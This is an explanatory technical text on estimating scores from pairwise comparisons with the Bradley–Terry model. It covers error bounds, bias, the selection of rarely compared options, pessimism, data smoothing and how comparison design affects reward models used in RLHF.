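The gap λ₂ is 1.0 for the chain, 10 for the star and 20 for the design that compares every pair twice. The gap limits the error in the difference between any two options' scores, because the effective resistance between them can't exceed 2/λ₂. The largest effective resistance equals this limit in the star (0.2) and in the all-pairs design (0.1).

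Ten options are split into two groups of five, and judges make 90 comparisons. They compare every pair within each group four times, which takes 80 comparisons, and use the other ten on a single pair that joins the groups. The spectral gap is then 2.1, and the estimated score difference between two options in different groups, neither of them in the joining pair, has a standard error of 1.10. If the judges instead spread the same ten comparisons over ten different cross-group pairs, two for each option, the gap rises to 4 and the standard error falls to about 0.83.

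A small spectral gap does not necessarily make the estimated difference between the two leading options imprecise. The effective resistance between two options is never more than the resistance of the wires that join them directly, so if judges compare the two leading options 400 times, the standard error of the difference between their scores is at most about 0.1, however poorly the rest of the graph is connected. The spectral gap matters when the analyst does not know in advance which options will lead, or needs to rule out every other option.

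### A guarantee for uneven designs

The variance formula is an approximation for large samples. For a long time, theorists could turn it into guarantees for every pair mainly when the pairs to compare were chosen uniformly at random. The bounds of Shah and colleagues apply to any connected graph, but they limit only the total error and don't show how it is divided among the options.

Han and colleagues supply a bound for each pair in any fixed design. Their theorem assumes that the scores span a bounded range and that λ₂ grows faster than (log n)² as the number of options n grows. For large n, with probability at least 1 − 1/n², the error in the estimated difference between i and j is then at most a constant times

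√(Rᵢⱼ log n) + (log n)²/λ₂,

for all pairs at once. The term with Rᵢⱼ is the random error already described, enlarged by log n so that it covers the unluckiest pair. The term with λ₂ covers what the wire analogy leaves out. The analogy treats the fit as if scores responded to results in a straight line, and the true response is curved.

The condition on λ₂ requires every option to have a minimum number of comparisons. The spectral gap is at most n/(n − 1) times the smallest number of comparisons that any option has, so a single option with too few comparisons violates the condition. For 1,000 options, (log n)² is about 48, but the theorem gives no constant, so this figure is only a guide to scale.

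A version for random designs is easier to apply. Let each pair have its own probability of selection, and let p_min be the smallest of these. Then the errors for all pairs shrink to zero as the number of options n grows, provided that n × p_min grows faster than (log n)². This condition does not limit how much more often judges compare the favoured pairs. For 1,000 options, every pair needs at least a chance of selection on the scale of 5%, or about 48 opponents per option, whereas a random graph typically becomes connected at 0.7%. If some pairs have no chance of selection, this version does not apply, and the analyst has to use the spectral gap of the actual graph.

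Errors that shrink to zero can do so slowly. In one of Han and colleagues' simulations, with pairs chosen evenly at random, the largest error over all pairs averaged 4.08 for 2,048 options and 2.31 for 16,384. Each option in the larger design had about 96 comparisons. With an error of 2.31, two evenly matched options would have a predicted split of 91:9. Most pairs had much smaller errors, but someone who picks the highest score among 16,384 options is especially likely to pick one with a large error.

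### Bias

The errors discussed so far are random and would average out if judges repeated the whole exercise many times, but bias would remain.

Maximum likelihood has some bias even for one pair, because the score difference is a curved function of the share of wins. Suppose A truly beats B 73% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.99. After 20 comparisons, A's observed share is typically about 10 points too high or too low. The estimated gap is 0.53 at 63% and 1.59 at 83%. These average 1.06, so the estimate is about 0.06 too high, which is much smaller than the random error of about 0.5. Textbooks usually ignore bias in large samples because it shrinks in proportion to the number of comparisons, while random error shrinks only in proportion to the square root of that number.

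This can fail when the design is uneven. Han and colleagues analyse a graph with two hubs. Judges compare each hub L times with each of the other n − 2 options and make no other comparisons, so they never compare the hubs directly. The stronger hub has a score of log 2, the weaker hub −log 2, and every other option zero. The stronger hub therefore beats each non-hub option at odds of 2 to 1, and each non-hub option beats the weaker hub at the same odds. The true gap between the hubs' scores is log 4, or about 1.39.

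For the random error, the wires give the answer. Each comparison has a conductance of 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, so a route from one hub to the other through one ordinary option has a resistance of 9/L. With n − 2 such routes side by side the total is 9/((n − 2)L), and the standard error is

3/√((n − 2)L).

More ordinary options mean more routes, and the random error keeps falling.

The bias has a different source. Each ordinary option has only 2L comparisons, so its estimated score may be well off. With L at 9, the typical error is 0.5. Against an opponent with the correct score of zero, the model predicts that the stronger hub wins 66.7% of the time. If the opponent's estimate is 0.5 too low the prediction is 76.7%, and if it is 0.5 too high the prediction is 54.8%. The average of those is 65.8%, less than the hub's true rate. Maximum likelihood makes expected wins equal actual wins, so it has to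 raise the hub's score to make up the shortfall. By the same mechanism it lowers the weaker hub's score. Han and colleagues calculate that together these shifts overstate the gap by about

3/(4L).

Adding ordinary options does not change the bias, because each new option has the same 2L comparisons and the same uncertainty. The standard error does shrink, so the bias exceeds it once n − 2 is greater than 16L. With L at 9 and 1,000 ordinary options, the bias is about 0.08 and the standard error 0.03. The estimated gap will be close to 1.47 when the true gap is 1.39, and a nominal 95% interval will contain the true gap only about a quarter of the time.

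In simulations with 2,048 options, the average error followed the predicted curve as L increased. It fell in proportion to 1/L while bias dominated, and in proportion to 1/√L once L was well past about 200. (This crossover is higher than the 128 that the 16L rule gives because the simulations measure random error by its average size, which is smaller than its standard deviation.)

This bias does little harm when the goal is to choose the best option. It exaggerates the gap between the hubs without reversing their order, so an analyst would pick the right hub and overestimate its lead. In a less symmetrical design, the bias could affect two strong options differently and might reorder them if they were close, but the two-hub example does not show this.

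Intervals can also become unreliable when there are more than two hubs. Han and colleagues also took 8,192 options and chose 20 for extra comparisons, raising the chance of comparing them with any given option from under 1% to 80%. The average error for pairs among the 20 fell from 0.34 to 0.039. But the share of 95% intervals that contained the true difference also fell substantially, while it stayed near 95% for the other options. The stated margins of error were therefore least reliable for the options with the most data. Correcting for the bias should help, but Han and colleagues leave an exact correction to future work.

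Limiting the range of scores can bias them in the opposite direction. Analysts sometimes forbid scores beyond a limit, such as ±1, to avoid infinite estimates. Wang, Shah and Ravi (2019), in *Stretching the Effectiveness of MLE from Accuracy to Bias for Pairwise Comparisons*, simulated 25 options with true scores spread evenly from −1 to 1 and five comparisons for every pair. With the limit set at exactly ±1, the estimated scores were on average too low for the top options and too high for the bottom ones. An option whose true score is 1 can only be estimated at 1 or below, so its average estimate must be too low.

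Raising the limit to 2 removed most of the bias. The cut-off then rarely applies, and its remaining effect partly offsets the overstatement caused by the curve. Wang and colleagues prove that, with k comparisons per pair, the worst bias is at least of order 1/√(nk) under the tight limit and at most of order log(nk)/(nk) under any looser one. They also prove that loosening the limit does not change the order of the mean squared error. Their proofs cover only the even design, but the looser limit also gave less bias in simulations where judges compared a random fraction of the pairs.

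A limit that is too tight makes the best option harder to identify. It pushes the leading options' scores together and can leave several tied at the maximum, which erases the data's evidence about which is best. Nobody knows the true range in advance, and Wang and colleagues advise setting a generous limit.

### When extra comparisons arrive unevenly

Adding a comparison never increases any effective resistance, by Rayleigh's monotonicity principle for circuits. Under the Bradley–Terry model, extra data therefore cannot increase the large-sample random error of maximum likelihood, whichever pairs are compared. Guarantees on the error have not followed as easily. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Top-K ranking with a monotone adversary*, study a graph that starts with evenly random pairs, to which someone who has seen the graph may add any others. They report that in some related problems,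 such as filling in the missing entries of a matrix, methods that work on evenly random data can fail dramatically after such additions.

In ranking, the known difficulty was in the proofs, which assumed that pairs were chosen independently and that every option had a similar number of comparisons. Guarantees without those assumptions were very loose. Yang and colleagues point out that one of them, applied to pairs chosen uniformly at random, required up to n times as many comparisons as necessary, where n is the number of options. Their own general theorem becomes weaker as the most frequently compared option gains more comparisons. Han and colleagues calculate that, for the two-hub design with all comparisons weighted equally, this theorem requires L, the number of comparisons per pair, to be of order n⁴(log n)², while their new bound only requires L to grow faster than (log n)². For 100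 options, ignoring constants, these expressions come to about two billion and 21 comparisons per pair.

Yang and colleagues propose giving some comparisons less weight. Each compared pair gets a weight, and the analyst maximises the weighted log-likelihood. An algorithm chooses the weights so that the weighted graph has a large enough spectral gap and no option or pair carries too much weight, which makes the graph resemble an evenly random one again. The algorithm uses only the record of which pairs judges compared, not which option won. If it also used the results, the weights could depend on lucky wins, and the proof would fail.

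With these weights, the method finds the top K options once the evenly random part of the data contains more than a constant times n log n/gap² comparisons. This is the same scaling as for purely random pairs and matches the minimum for any method, as long as the gap is below about 1/log n. For larger gaps, the guarantee may require up to (log n)² times the minimum.

The 2026 bound removes much of the reason for reweighting. Adding pairs cannot lower the spectral gap, so in the setting of Yang and colleagues, the bound implies that plain maximum likelihood achieves an error of the same order as reweighting. This result requires scores in a bounded range and essentially the same condition on the evenly random part.

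Reweighting can also increase the error in the scores when the model is right. Suppose judges compare every pair of the ten options twice, then compare options 1 and 2 another 1,000 times. The analyst can fit the data as they are, or weight that pair down to count as two comparisons like the rest.

| Pair | Standard error without the extra 1,000 | Extra comparisons at full weight | Extra comparisons weighted down |
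|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.57 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

At full weight, the extra comparisons settle the order of options 1 and 2 and help a little in placing both against the others. Down-weighting them loses nearly all of this benefit. If 1 and 2 are the front-runners, which is often why judges compared them so many times, down-weighting discards the most useful part of the data. The table also shows that the extra thousand judgements leave the uncertainty about options 3 and 4 unchanged.

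## Why the highest estimated score can belong to a rarely compared option

An analyst who picks the option with the highest estimated score tends to pick one whose estimate is too high. The fewer comparisons an option has, the more widely its estimate scatters around its true score. If many options have few comparisons, some of their estimates will be far above their true scores by chance. The highest estimate is then likely to be one of these, unless the best option leads by much more than the usual error.

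Suppose the best option has a true score of 1, and judges have compared it so often that its estimate is almost exact. Its rivals all have a true score of 0, and judges have compared each rival 16 times with an equally good opponent whose score the analyst knows. Each rival has a 3.8% chance of winning at least 12 of its 16 comparisons, which would put its estimate above 1. The chance that at least one rival gets a higher estimate than the best option is 54% with 20 rivals and 98% with 100. If judges compared each rival 400 times instead, a rival would need at least 293 wins, which practically never happens.

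Each option's estimated score is as likely to be too low as too high. But the highest estimate tends to be too high, because the analyst selects it for being the highest. Economists call this the winner's curse.

Rarely compared options also tend to appear at the bottom of the ranking. If 100 options are equally good, and half have 16 comparisons each while the other half have 400, the options ranked first and last will practically always be ones with 16 comparisons.

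### One comparison against a thousand

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, give an example with three options. Option 1 has a true score of 1, and options 2 and 3 have true scores of 0. Judges compare option 1 with option 2 a thousand times and with option 3 once. Option 1's estimated lead over option 2 has a standard error of about 0.07. Option 3 wins its single comparison with probability 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27. If it wins, it is unbeaten, so Ford's condition fails and maximum likelihood gives it an infinite score. The analyst then picks option 3, although judges would prefer option 1 to it about 73 times in 100.

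If option 3 loses its comparison, its score is minus infinity. The analyst then picks the right option, but the scores still predict badly because they imply that option 3 has no chance of beating option 1. The average loss on new comparisons can therefore be arbitrarily large, whichever way the single comparison goes. Zhu and colleagues call this reward overfitting, and the wrong choice that can follow from it reward overoptimization.

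Their formal result makes the number of comparisons random. Each of n comparisons pairs option 1 with option 3 with probability 1/n and with option 2 otherwise. The probability of exactly one comparison with option 3 is

n × (1/n) × (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹,

which is about 1/e, or 0.37, when n is large. Multiplying by the 0.27 chance that option 3 wins gives 0.099, which Zhu and colleagues state as "at least 0.09". The full error rate in this design is about 12%, because option 3 can also come out ahead by winning, say, both of two comparisons or two of three. In a further 37% of cases judges never compare option 3 at all, and the data then do not identify its score.

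The 10% error rate is for a single rare option, and Zhu and colleagues note that adding more rare options brings the probability of failure close to 1. If there are 30, and each has a 9.9% chance of being compared with option 1 exactly once and winning, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.901³⁰, or 96%. If judges compare each of the 30 with option 1 exactly once, the chance that at least one wins is 99.99%. Even if all 30 were 4 points below option 1, so that each would lose to it 98 times in 100, one of them would still get the highest estimated score 42% of the time after one comparison each.

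More comparisons of the rare options correct the choice of best option, but a few are not enough. The next table again uses rare options with a true score of 0 and shows the chance that their estimated scores exceed option 1's.

| Comparisons of each rare option with option 1 | One given rare option finishes above option 1 | At least one of 30 does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 99.99% |
| 5 | 12% | 98% |
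| 21 | 1.1% | 29% |
| 51 | 0.02% | 0.7% |

With five comparisons each, most of the top-scoring options have lost once or twice, so their estimates are finite, but the error is almost as common as before. Infinite scores are thus only the most extreme form of the problem, and removing them does not necessarily remove the error.

The penalty on squared scores described earlier can help if it is strong enough. Suppose that 8 of the 30 rare options win their only comparison with option 1 and 22 lose. With λ = 1, option 1 scores 0.88 and each of the 8 winners scores 0.58, so the analyst chooses correctly. With λ = 0.1, option 1 scores 1.29 and the winners rank above it at 2.43. The stronger penalty works because it limits how much a single win can add to a score, while option 1 gains from 22 wins. If there is only one rare option and it wins its comparison, it stays ahead by 0.18 even with λ =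 1. Choosing it is a defensible guess if the analyst knows nothing else about it, since it has beaten the strongest opponent available.

### Why consistency does not rule this out

Maximum likelihood is consistent, meaning that its estimates converge on the true scores as the data grow. Zhu and colleagues prove this for the same three-option setting, so their two results may seem to contradict each other.

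The consistency result applies when the options and each pair's share of comparisons stay fixed as the total grows. If one comparison in a thousand involves option 3, then 51,000 comparisons will include about 51 of option 3, and by the table above it will hardly ever finish first. In the example where consistency fails, option 3's share is 1/n, which shrinks as the total n grows, so judges compare option 3 once on average whether the total is a thousand or a million.

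Which result applies to a real project depends on whether the new comparisons involve existing options or new ones. An organiser who doubles the data by asking judges about the same options again can rely on consistency. But if the organiser doubles the data by adding new options with one comparison each, the number of rarely compared options also doubles, and a wrong choice becomes more likely. Zhu and colleagues say their example models this second situation, in which the number of comparisons is comparable to the number of quantities to estimate.

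### Errors that spread through shared features

A reward model scores all responses using shared parameters, so comparisons between common responses also affect the scores of rarely compared ones. This might correct errors in the rare responses' scores, but it can also spread errors from one response to another. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives an example of such spreading.

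The paper's example is abstract, but one can picture it as four responses that differ in two features. Including a table lowers a response's true score by 1, and including an example raises it by 0.1. The model correctly treats scores as sums of feature effects and has to estimate the two effects.

| Response | True score |
|---|---|
| Table and example | −0.9 |
| Table only | −1 |
| Neither | 0 |
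| Example only | 0.1 |

Judges compare the response that has both features with the "table only" response n − 1 times, which measures the effect of the example precisely. They compare "table only" with "neither" only once. If the judge prefers "table only", which happens with probability 0.27, the model estimates that tables raise the score. One of the two responses with tables then gets the highest estimated score, although both are at least 1 point worse than the best response.

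The expected loss is therefore at least 0.27 × 1 = 0.27, however large n is. Zhu and colleagues state a weaker bound, that choosing the option with the highest estimate gives an expected loss of at least 0.1 for every n above 1. Their model bounds the feature effects, so this failure doesn't depend on infinite scores.

The wrongly chosen response can be one that judges have seen n − 1 times, because they rarely compared the feature that decides its score. For a model with shared parameters, counting how often each response appears is therefore not enough to find the doubtful scores. Finding them requires checking how well the comparisons measure each feature, which is what coverage means in this setting.

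### Pessimism

If large errors mostly come from thin data, an analyst can mark down each score according to how thin its data are. This is pessimism, and the 2023 paper analyses a version of it. For separate options the rule amounts to

cautious score of option i = estimated lead of i over a reference option − c × √R,

where R is the effective resistance between option i and the reference option, and c sets the degree of caution. The analyst picks the highest cautious score. Zhu and colleagues advise using a reference that is common in the data. Without a reference, the uncertainty about the scores' overall level would enter every option's deduction.

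In the three-option case, take option 1 as the reference, limit all leads to at most 2, and set c at 4, which is twice the standard error for evenly matched options. Suppose option 3 has won its only comparison. Its lead is 2 and its deduction is 4, so its cautious score is −2. Option 2 has a lead of −1 and a deduction of 0.13, so its score is −1.13. Option 1 scores 0, the highest of the three, so the analyst picks it.

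If every estimated lead is within its own deduction of the truth, pessimism limits the loss to at most twice the best option's deduction. The chosen option's true lead is at least its cautious score. Because the analyst chooses the highest cautious score, that score is at least as high as the best option's, which is at most two deductions below the best option's true lead. This limit doesn't depend on errors in the scores of rare, inferior options. Choosing the highest plain estimate, however, can lose as much as the error for the best option plus the error for the option chosen in its place.

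The guarantee requires judges to have compared the best option often enough, which Zhu and colleagues express as a minimum share of all comparisons. If they did not, it still holds relative to any well-compared option that the analyst would be content to match. In a model with shared features, the comparisons only need to measure the relevant features well. In the example with tables, judges never see the best response, but n − 1 comparisons measure the effect of its one feature, and the loss of the cautious choice shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

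The scores must also be bounded. Subtracting 4 from an infinite score leaves it infinite, and with a limit of 5 instead of 2, option 3 would have a cautious score of 1 and would win. Raising the limit weakens the protection unless c also rises, and in the theorem c grows roughly exponentially with the limit. This is in tension with Wang and colleagues' advice to set a generous limit.

### Uncertainty estimates for reward models

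For a neural network there is no exact equivalent of effective resistance, and Zhu and colleagues warn that computing reliable intervals can be hard and costly. Developers use approximations. One is to train several reward models and treat their disagreement as the uncertainty. Another keeps the network fixed, apart from its last layer, and computes

uncertainty = √(zᵀH⁻¹z),

where z is the list of features that the network computes for a response and H adds up the squared feature differences in the training pairs, plus a small constant. H plays the part of the Laplacian, and the uncertainty is large when few training pairs differed in the features that the response has.

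*RewardUQ* (2026), a study from ETH Zurich, compares this formula with three other methods: a set of small networks added to one language model, a set of lightly retrained versions of the whole model, and a DPO-trained model with parts switched off at random. It trains them on three preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 pairs, starting from models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals for the two responses do not overlap. The study's ranking score rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones.

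The formula for the last layer did best in most settings but fell behind the set of small networks on one dataset. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods that leave the underlying language model unchanged did much better when it had already learned to score responses. Larger models brought smaller and smaller gains, which the study attributes to their overconfidence.

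*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) checks each method's predictions on the half of the responses it is most certain about. On three datasets, existing methods' predictions were more accurate on this half than on a random half, but the gain varied by dataset and measure. The paper's new method did best on all three datasets, but this result still needs an independent test.

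These findings suggest that uncertainty estimates contain usable information, but they do not establish that cautious scores pick better responses. Both evaluations average over many responses or pairs, whereas a search for the maximum picks out the few responses with the largest upward errors, and a single overconfident interval among them can lead to the wrong choice. *RewardUQ* deliberately omits tests in reinforcement learning. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead builds caution into training, fine-tuning the reward model to keep it from overrating the policy's responses.

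### Iterative data smoothing

Zhu and colleagues proposed iterative data smoothing in 2024 as a way to get the effect of pessimism without computing any intervals. Each comparison has a label, which starts at 1 for the option that won. After each pass through the data, the algorithm updates the scores in the usual way and then moves every label part of the way towards the model's own prediction:

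new label = (1 − β) × old label + β × predicted probability.

When each option has its own score and the training steps are small, the changes in a score and a label are both proportional to the gap between label and prediction, so they stay in a fixed ratio. Suppose that whenever a label falls by 0.1, the winner's score rises by 0.005 and the loser's falls by 0.005. A label can't fall by more than 1, so one comparison can never move a score by more than 0.05, however long training lasts. A thousand comparisons can together move it by up to 50, so the limit barely matters for options compared that often.

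When option 3 wins its only comparison in the three-option case, the scores settle at 0.46 for option 1, 0.03 for option 3 and −0.49 for option 2. Option 1 ranks first, and the predicted preference between options 1 and 2 is 72:28, close to the true 73:27. Option 3's score stays near its starting value because one comparison is too little data to move it far.

In Zhu and colleagues' equations, all comparisons of a pair share one label, and the scores stop changing only when they are all equal. One would therefore have to stop training before the well-supported gaps shrink too. The calculation above gives each comparison its own label, as the published algorithm does, and the gap between options 1 and 2 then settles at 0.95.

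They first tested the method on simulated data, using the unbalanced design with 10 or 20 options and 60 comparisons. The loss on fresh comparisons kept falling with smoothing, but fell and then rose with maximum likelihood and pessimism. When they optimised a policy against the scores, only smoothing led to the best option. They suggest that pessimism failed because their simulation put no limit on the scores. The policy test used only one random seed. They explain that the outcome depends heavily on which comparisons occur, so one run can't show how often each method succeeds. The design also favours smoothing, because the best option has the most comparisons.

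The second test used neural networks and a public dataset of conversations in which people had judged responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. Zhu and colleagues treated the scores from a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true scores and used them to relabel the data. They then trained reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on the new labels. Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two passes through the data, while the loss under smoothing continued to fall. When they trained a language model of 125 million parameters against each reward model, true quality began to drop within a few thousand steps with the ordinary reward model but kept rising with the smoothed one. Their experiments on a dataset of summaries also favoured smoothing. These results are encouraging, but the models were tiny by 2026 standards and the true scores came from another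 reward model instead of human judges.

### Early stopping

Developers commonly train a reward model for only one pass through the data, because its loss on fresh comparisons can rise after that. Zhu and colleagues offer an explanation for why stopping early helps. If all scores start out equal, then after a single gradient step

score of i − score of j = α × [(wins − losses of i) − (wins − losses of j)],

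where α is the step size. An option with one comparison can be at most one win ahead, so it cannot overtake an option that has won 731 of 1,000.

Wins minus losses is a poor measure of quality when options have different numbers of comparisons. An option that wins 55 of 100 comparisons scores 10, and one that wins 5 of 5 scores 5, so the first ranks higher. Yet an option with a true win rate of 55% would win five out of five only 5% of the time, so the unbeaten option is probably better if their opponents were equally strong. Likewise, an option that wins 520 of 1,000 comparisons (a score of 40) ranks above one that wins 65 of 100 (a score of 30).

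Maximum likelihood tends to put rarely compared options at both ends of the ranking, whereas a single gradient step tends to put often-compared options there. The step changes each option's score in proportion to its wins minus its losses, regardless of how strong its opponents were. At a given win rate, options with more comparisons therefore move further up or down. Real reward models will show this bias in a weaker and less regular form, because a full pass through a large dataset takes many steps and a neural network shares parameters between responses.

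### When the rare option really is the best

All these remedies make options with little data harder to choose, and sometimes one of those options is the best. With the limit of 2 and c at 4, an option that judges have compared once with the reference has a cautious score of at most −2. It can't be chosen even if it is truly 2 points better, which means judges would prefer it 88% of the time. It needs at least five comparisons, and with exactly five it must win them all, which an option that is truly 2 points better does 53% of the time. In return, 30 options that are each 1 point worse than the reference lead to a wrong choice only 4% of the time after five comparisons each, compared with 98% for maximum likelihood.

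Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, treat the two errors as separate problems. They construct one three-option example in which a rarely compared bad option looks good and another in which a rarely compared good option looks bad. In both, DPO and several related training methods fail with probability at least 1/(e(1 + e)), the same 0.099 as before. Their cautious method finds the best policy in the first example but still loses more than 0.2 in true score in the second.

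The data alone can't correct the error in the second example, because the good option lost its only comparison. Rashidinejad and Tian therefore also use the initial model, from before preference training, which in this example already favoured the good option. They adjust the labels during training so that pairs with few comparisons keep the initial model's preference, while pairs with many comparisons follow the judges. This helps only to the extent that the initial model's preferences are sound. Iterative data smoothing, by contrast, isn't guaranteed to stay close to an initial model that already has preferences.

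How much to distrust a rarely compared option's high score depends on where the option came from. If the rarely compared options are random samples from a language model, most will be ordinary, and a high score is most likely due to a lucky win. If someone added an option because they expected it to beat the current leader, as with a new entry in a public ranking, a high early score is more believable, and discounting it heavily would leave good new options ranked too low.

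## When the winner depends on which pairs were compared

If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and the comparison graph is connected, comparing some pairs more often than others only increases the number of judgements needed to find the best option, because random error and bias both shrink as judges repeat the comparisons. But if preferences do not follow the model, two analysts can collect unlimited judgements from the same people about the same options and still get different winners because they compared the pairs in different proportions.

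### The Condorcet winner and the Borda winner

When no set of scores matches people's preferences, there is no "true score" to rank options by, so "best" needs another definition. Two common ones come from voting theory. The Condorcet winner is the option that a majority prefers to each rival. The Borda winner is the option with the highest average win rate, with every rival counting equally. Under the Bradley–Terry model these are the same option, but in general they can differ, and in a case like rock–paper–scissors there is no Condorcet winner.

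Suppose response A takes a side in a political dispute. Responses B and C are neutral, but C is badly written. Of the people asked, 60% rank A first and 40% rank it last, and 95% prefer B to C.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 95% | 67.5% |
| C | 40% | 5% | – | 22.5% |

A is the Condorcet winner and B is the Borda winner. Each person has a consistent ranking, and the majorities are also consistent (A over B, B over C, A over C). But the preferences violate strong stochastic transitivity. Because 60% prefer A to B and 95% prefer B to C, the Bradley–Terry model requires at least 95% to prefer A to C, but only 60% do.

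### One population, two winners

If judges compare each of the three pairs a million times and A's score is fixed at 0, the maximum likelihood estimates are 0.22 for B and −1.13 for C.

| Preference | True share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 44.4% |
| A over C | 60% | 75.6% |
| B over C | 95% | 79.4% |

If the fit is correct, each option's expected wins equal its actual wins. Per hundred comparisons of each pair, A wins 60 + 60 = 120, and the model's expected total is 44.4 + 75.6 = 120. B wins 40 + 95 = 135, and its expected total is 55.6 + 79.4 = 135. C wins 45, and its expected total is 24.4 + 20.6 = 45. B's lead has a standard error of about 0.002, so it is statistically beyond doubt, even though most people prefer A to B.

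If judges compare A with B and A with C as before but rarely compare B with C, the fit depends almost entirely on A's results. A beats each rival at odds of 3 to 2, so its score is log 1.5, or 0.41, above both, and it ranks first.

A does equally well against B and C, which under the model means that B and C are equally good, but the direct comparisons put B ahead of C by log 19, or 2.94. The more often judges compare B with C, the further the fit raises B's score and lowers C's, and B's score needs to rise by only 0.41 to overtake A's.

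To find the tipping point, suppose A and B have equal scores. The model would then predict that A wins 50 of 100 comparisons with B, so matching A's total of 120 wins requires 70 predicted wins against C. Because B has the same score as A, its predicted win rate against C is also 70%. If judges compare B with C w times as often as each other pair, B's predicted wins are 50 + 70w and its actual wins are 40 + 95w. These are equal when w is 0.4.

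| Comparisons of B with C, per comparison of each other pair | B's lead over A | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | −0.41 | A |
| 0.4 | 0 | Tie |
| 1 | 0.22 | B |
| 10 | 0.67 | B |
| Almost all comparisons | 0.82 | B |

### The closest model, weighted by the design

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give the general reason. They prove that, with unlimited data, the usual training loss equals

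constant + Σ (pair's share of all comparisons) × D(true preference, predicted preference),

where the sum runs over all pairs. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a true share p and a predicted share q is p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)). It is zero when the prediction is right and grows as the prediction gets worse. Training therefore finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true preferences, and "closest" depends on how often each pair was compared.

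The next table applies this to the two sets of scores from the example.

| Misfit D | B 0.22 above A, C far below | A 0.41 above both |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.049 | 0 |
| A and C | 0.059 | 0 |
| B and C | 0.099 | 0.495 |
| Average, all pairs compared equally | 0.069 | 0.165 |
| Average, 1% of comparisons between B and C | 0.054 | 0.005 |

The scores that put A on top predict the comparisons between B and C badly. If every pair is compared equally often, that error adds a lot to the loss, so the fit spreads the error over all three pairs. If only 1% of comparisons are between B and C, the error adds almost nothing to the loss.

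If the Bradley–Terry model is true, the true scores make every term zero, so no choice of weights can change which scores are best. The theorem guarantees correct predictions only for pairs that judges compared. Predicting the other pairs correctly also requires that the graph be connected and that the model hold for those pairs.

A good fit is weak evidence that the conditions hold. If judges never compare B with C, the scores with A on top fit all the data exactly, yet they predict an even split between B and C when the true split is 95:5. Any design without a closed loop of comparisons, such as a chain or a star, has the same problem, because its data cannot contradict the model.

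Pukdee and colleagues also simulated preferences that no Bradley–Terry model can match. As the data grew from 128 to 131,072 comparisons, the typical error in the fitted scores, relative to those of the closest Bradley–Terry model, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The average error in the predicted preferences fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 points at the largest sample in the simulation where a Bradley–Terry model did match the preferences. Both simulations were built to have the same closest model, so they confirm what training converges to but do not test whether comparing different pairs would change the winner.

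### Why real preferences depart from the model

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025) cite evidence that people's preferences can be circular and can depend on context beyond the prompt and the two responses. They split a trained policy's shortfall from the best policy into error from using the wrong model, random error and a small remainder. Their method reduces the random error but does not change the error from using the wrong model. Collecting more comparisons in the same proportions would have the same effect.

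Disagreement between people is enough to make the model fail, as response A showed. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat this disagreement as a case of hidden context, which is anything that affects a judgement but is not an input to the reward model. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about grants for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grants less, although they matter a great deal to the minority who need them.

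Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when judges compare pairs chosen uniformly at random, the fitted scores rank the options by their average win rates, so the Borda winner gets the top score. This follows from the balance of wins used above. If option i has a higher score than option j, the model gives i a better chance against every opponent, so i has a higher expected total of wins, and the expected totals equal the actual ones. A penalty on squared scores doesn't change the order, because it only adds a term that also rises with the score.

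One might prefer the option with the highest average utility, where utility is how much a person values an option. The fitted order matches the order of average utilities if hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every option. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that without such an assumption, no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons, even with unlimited data, because a comparison records which option someone liked better but not by how much.

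They also tested hidden context on the public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness judgements. They trained reward models on the helpfulness judgements, the harmlessness judgements and both together, then checked how often each model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on prompts designed to elicit harm. The rates were 52.4% for helpfulness, 3.7% for harmlessness and 25.1% for both. So the proportions in which developers mix criteria matter, much like the proportions of different pairs. When a model trained on both estimated a range of scores for each response and chose by the low end, the rate fell to 13.4%. This resembles the pessimism described earlier, but it marks responses down for disagreement between judgements, which remains however much data one collects.

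### Comparing mostly neighbours

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how much average utility a method can lose when people have different preferences. They assume each person's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model. Each person has their own utilities between 0 and 1, which are multiplied by a constant β that sets how consistently people choose the option they value more. They measure the loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of what the method chooses.

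They prove that if judges compare mostly neighbouring options in a sequence, distortion has no upper limit. Their construction uses three groups of equal size. These are its first four options with β at 5:

| Option | Utility for group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average | Share preferring it to the option before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.333 | – |
| 2 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.325 | 50.9% |
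| 3 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.305 | 52.3% |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.265 | 55.0% |

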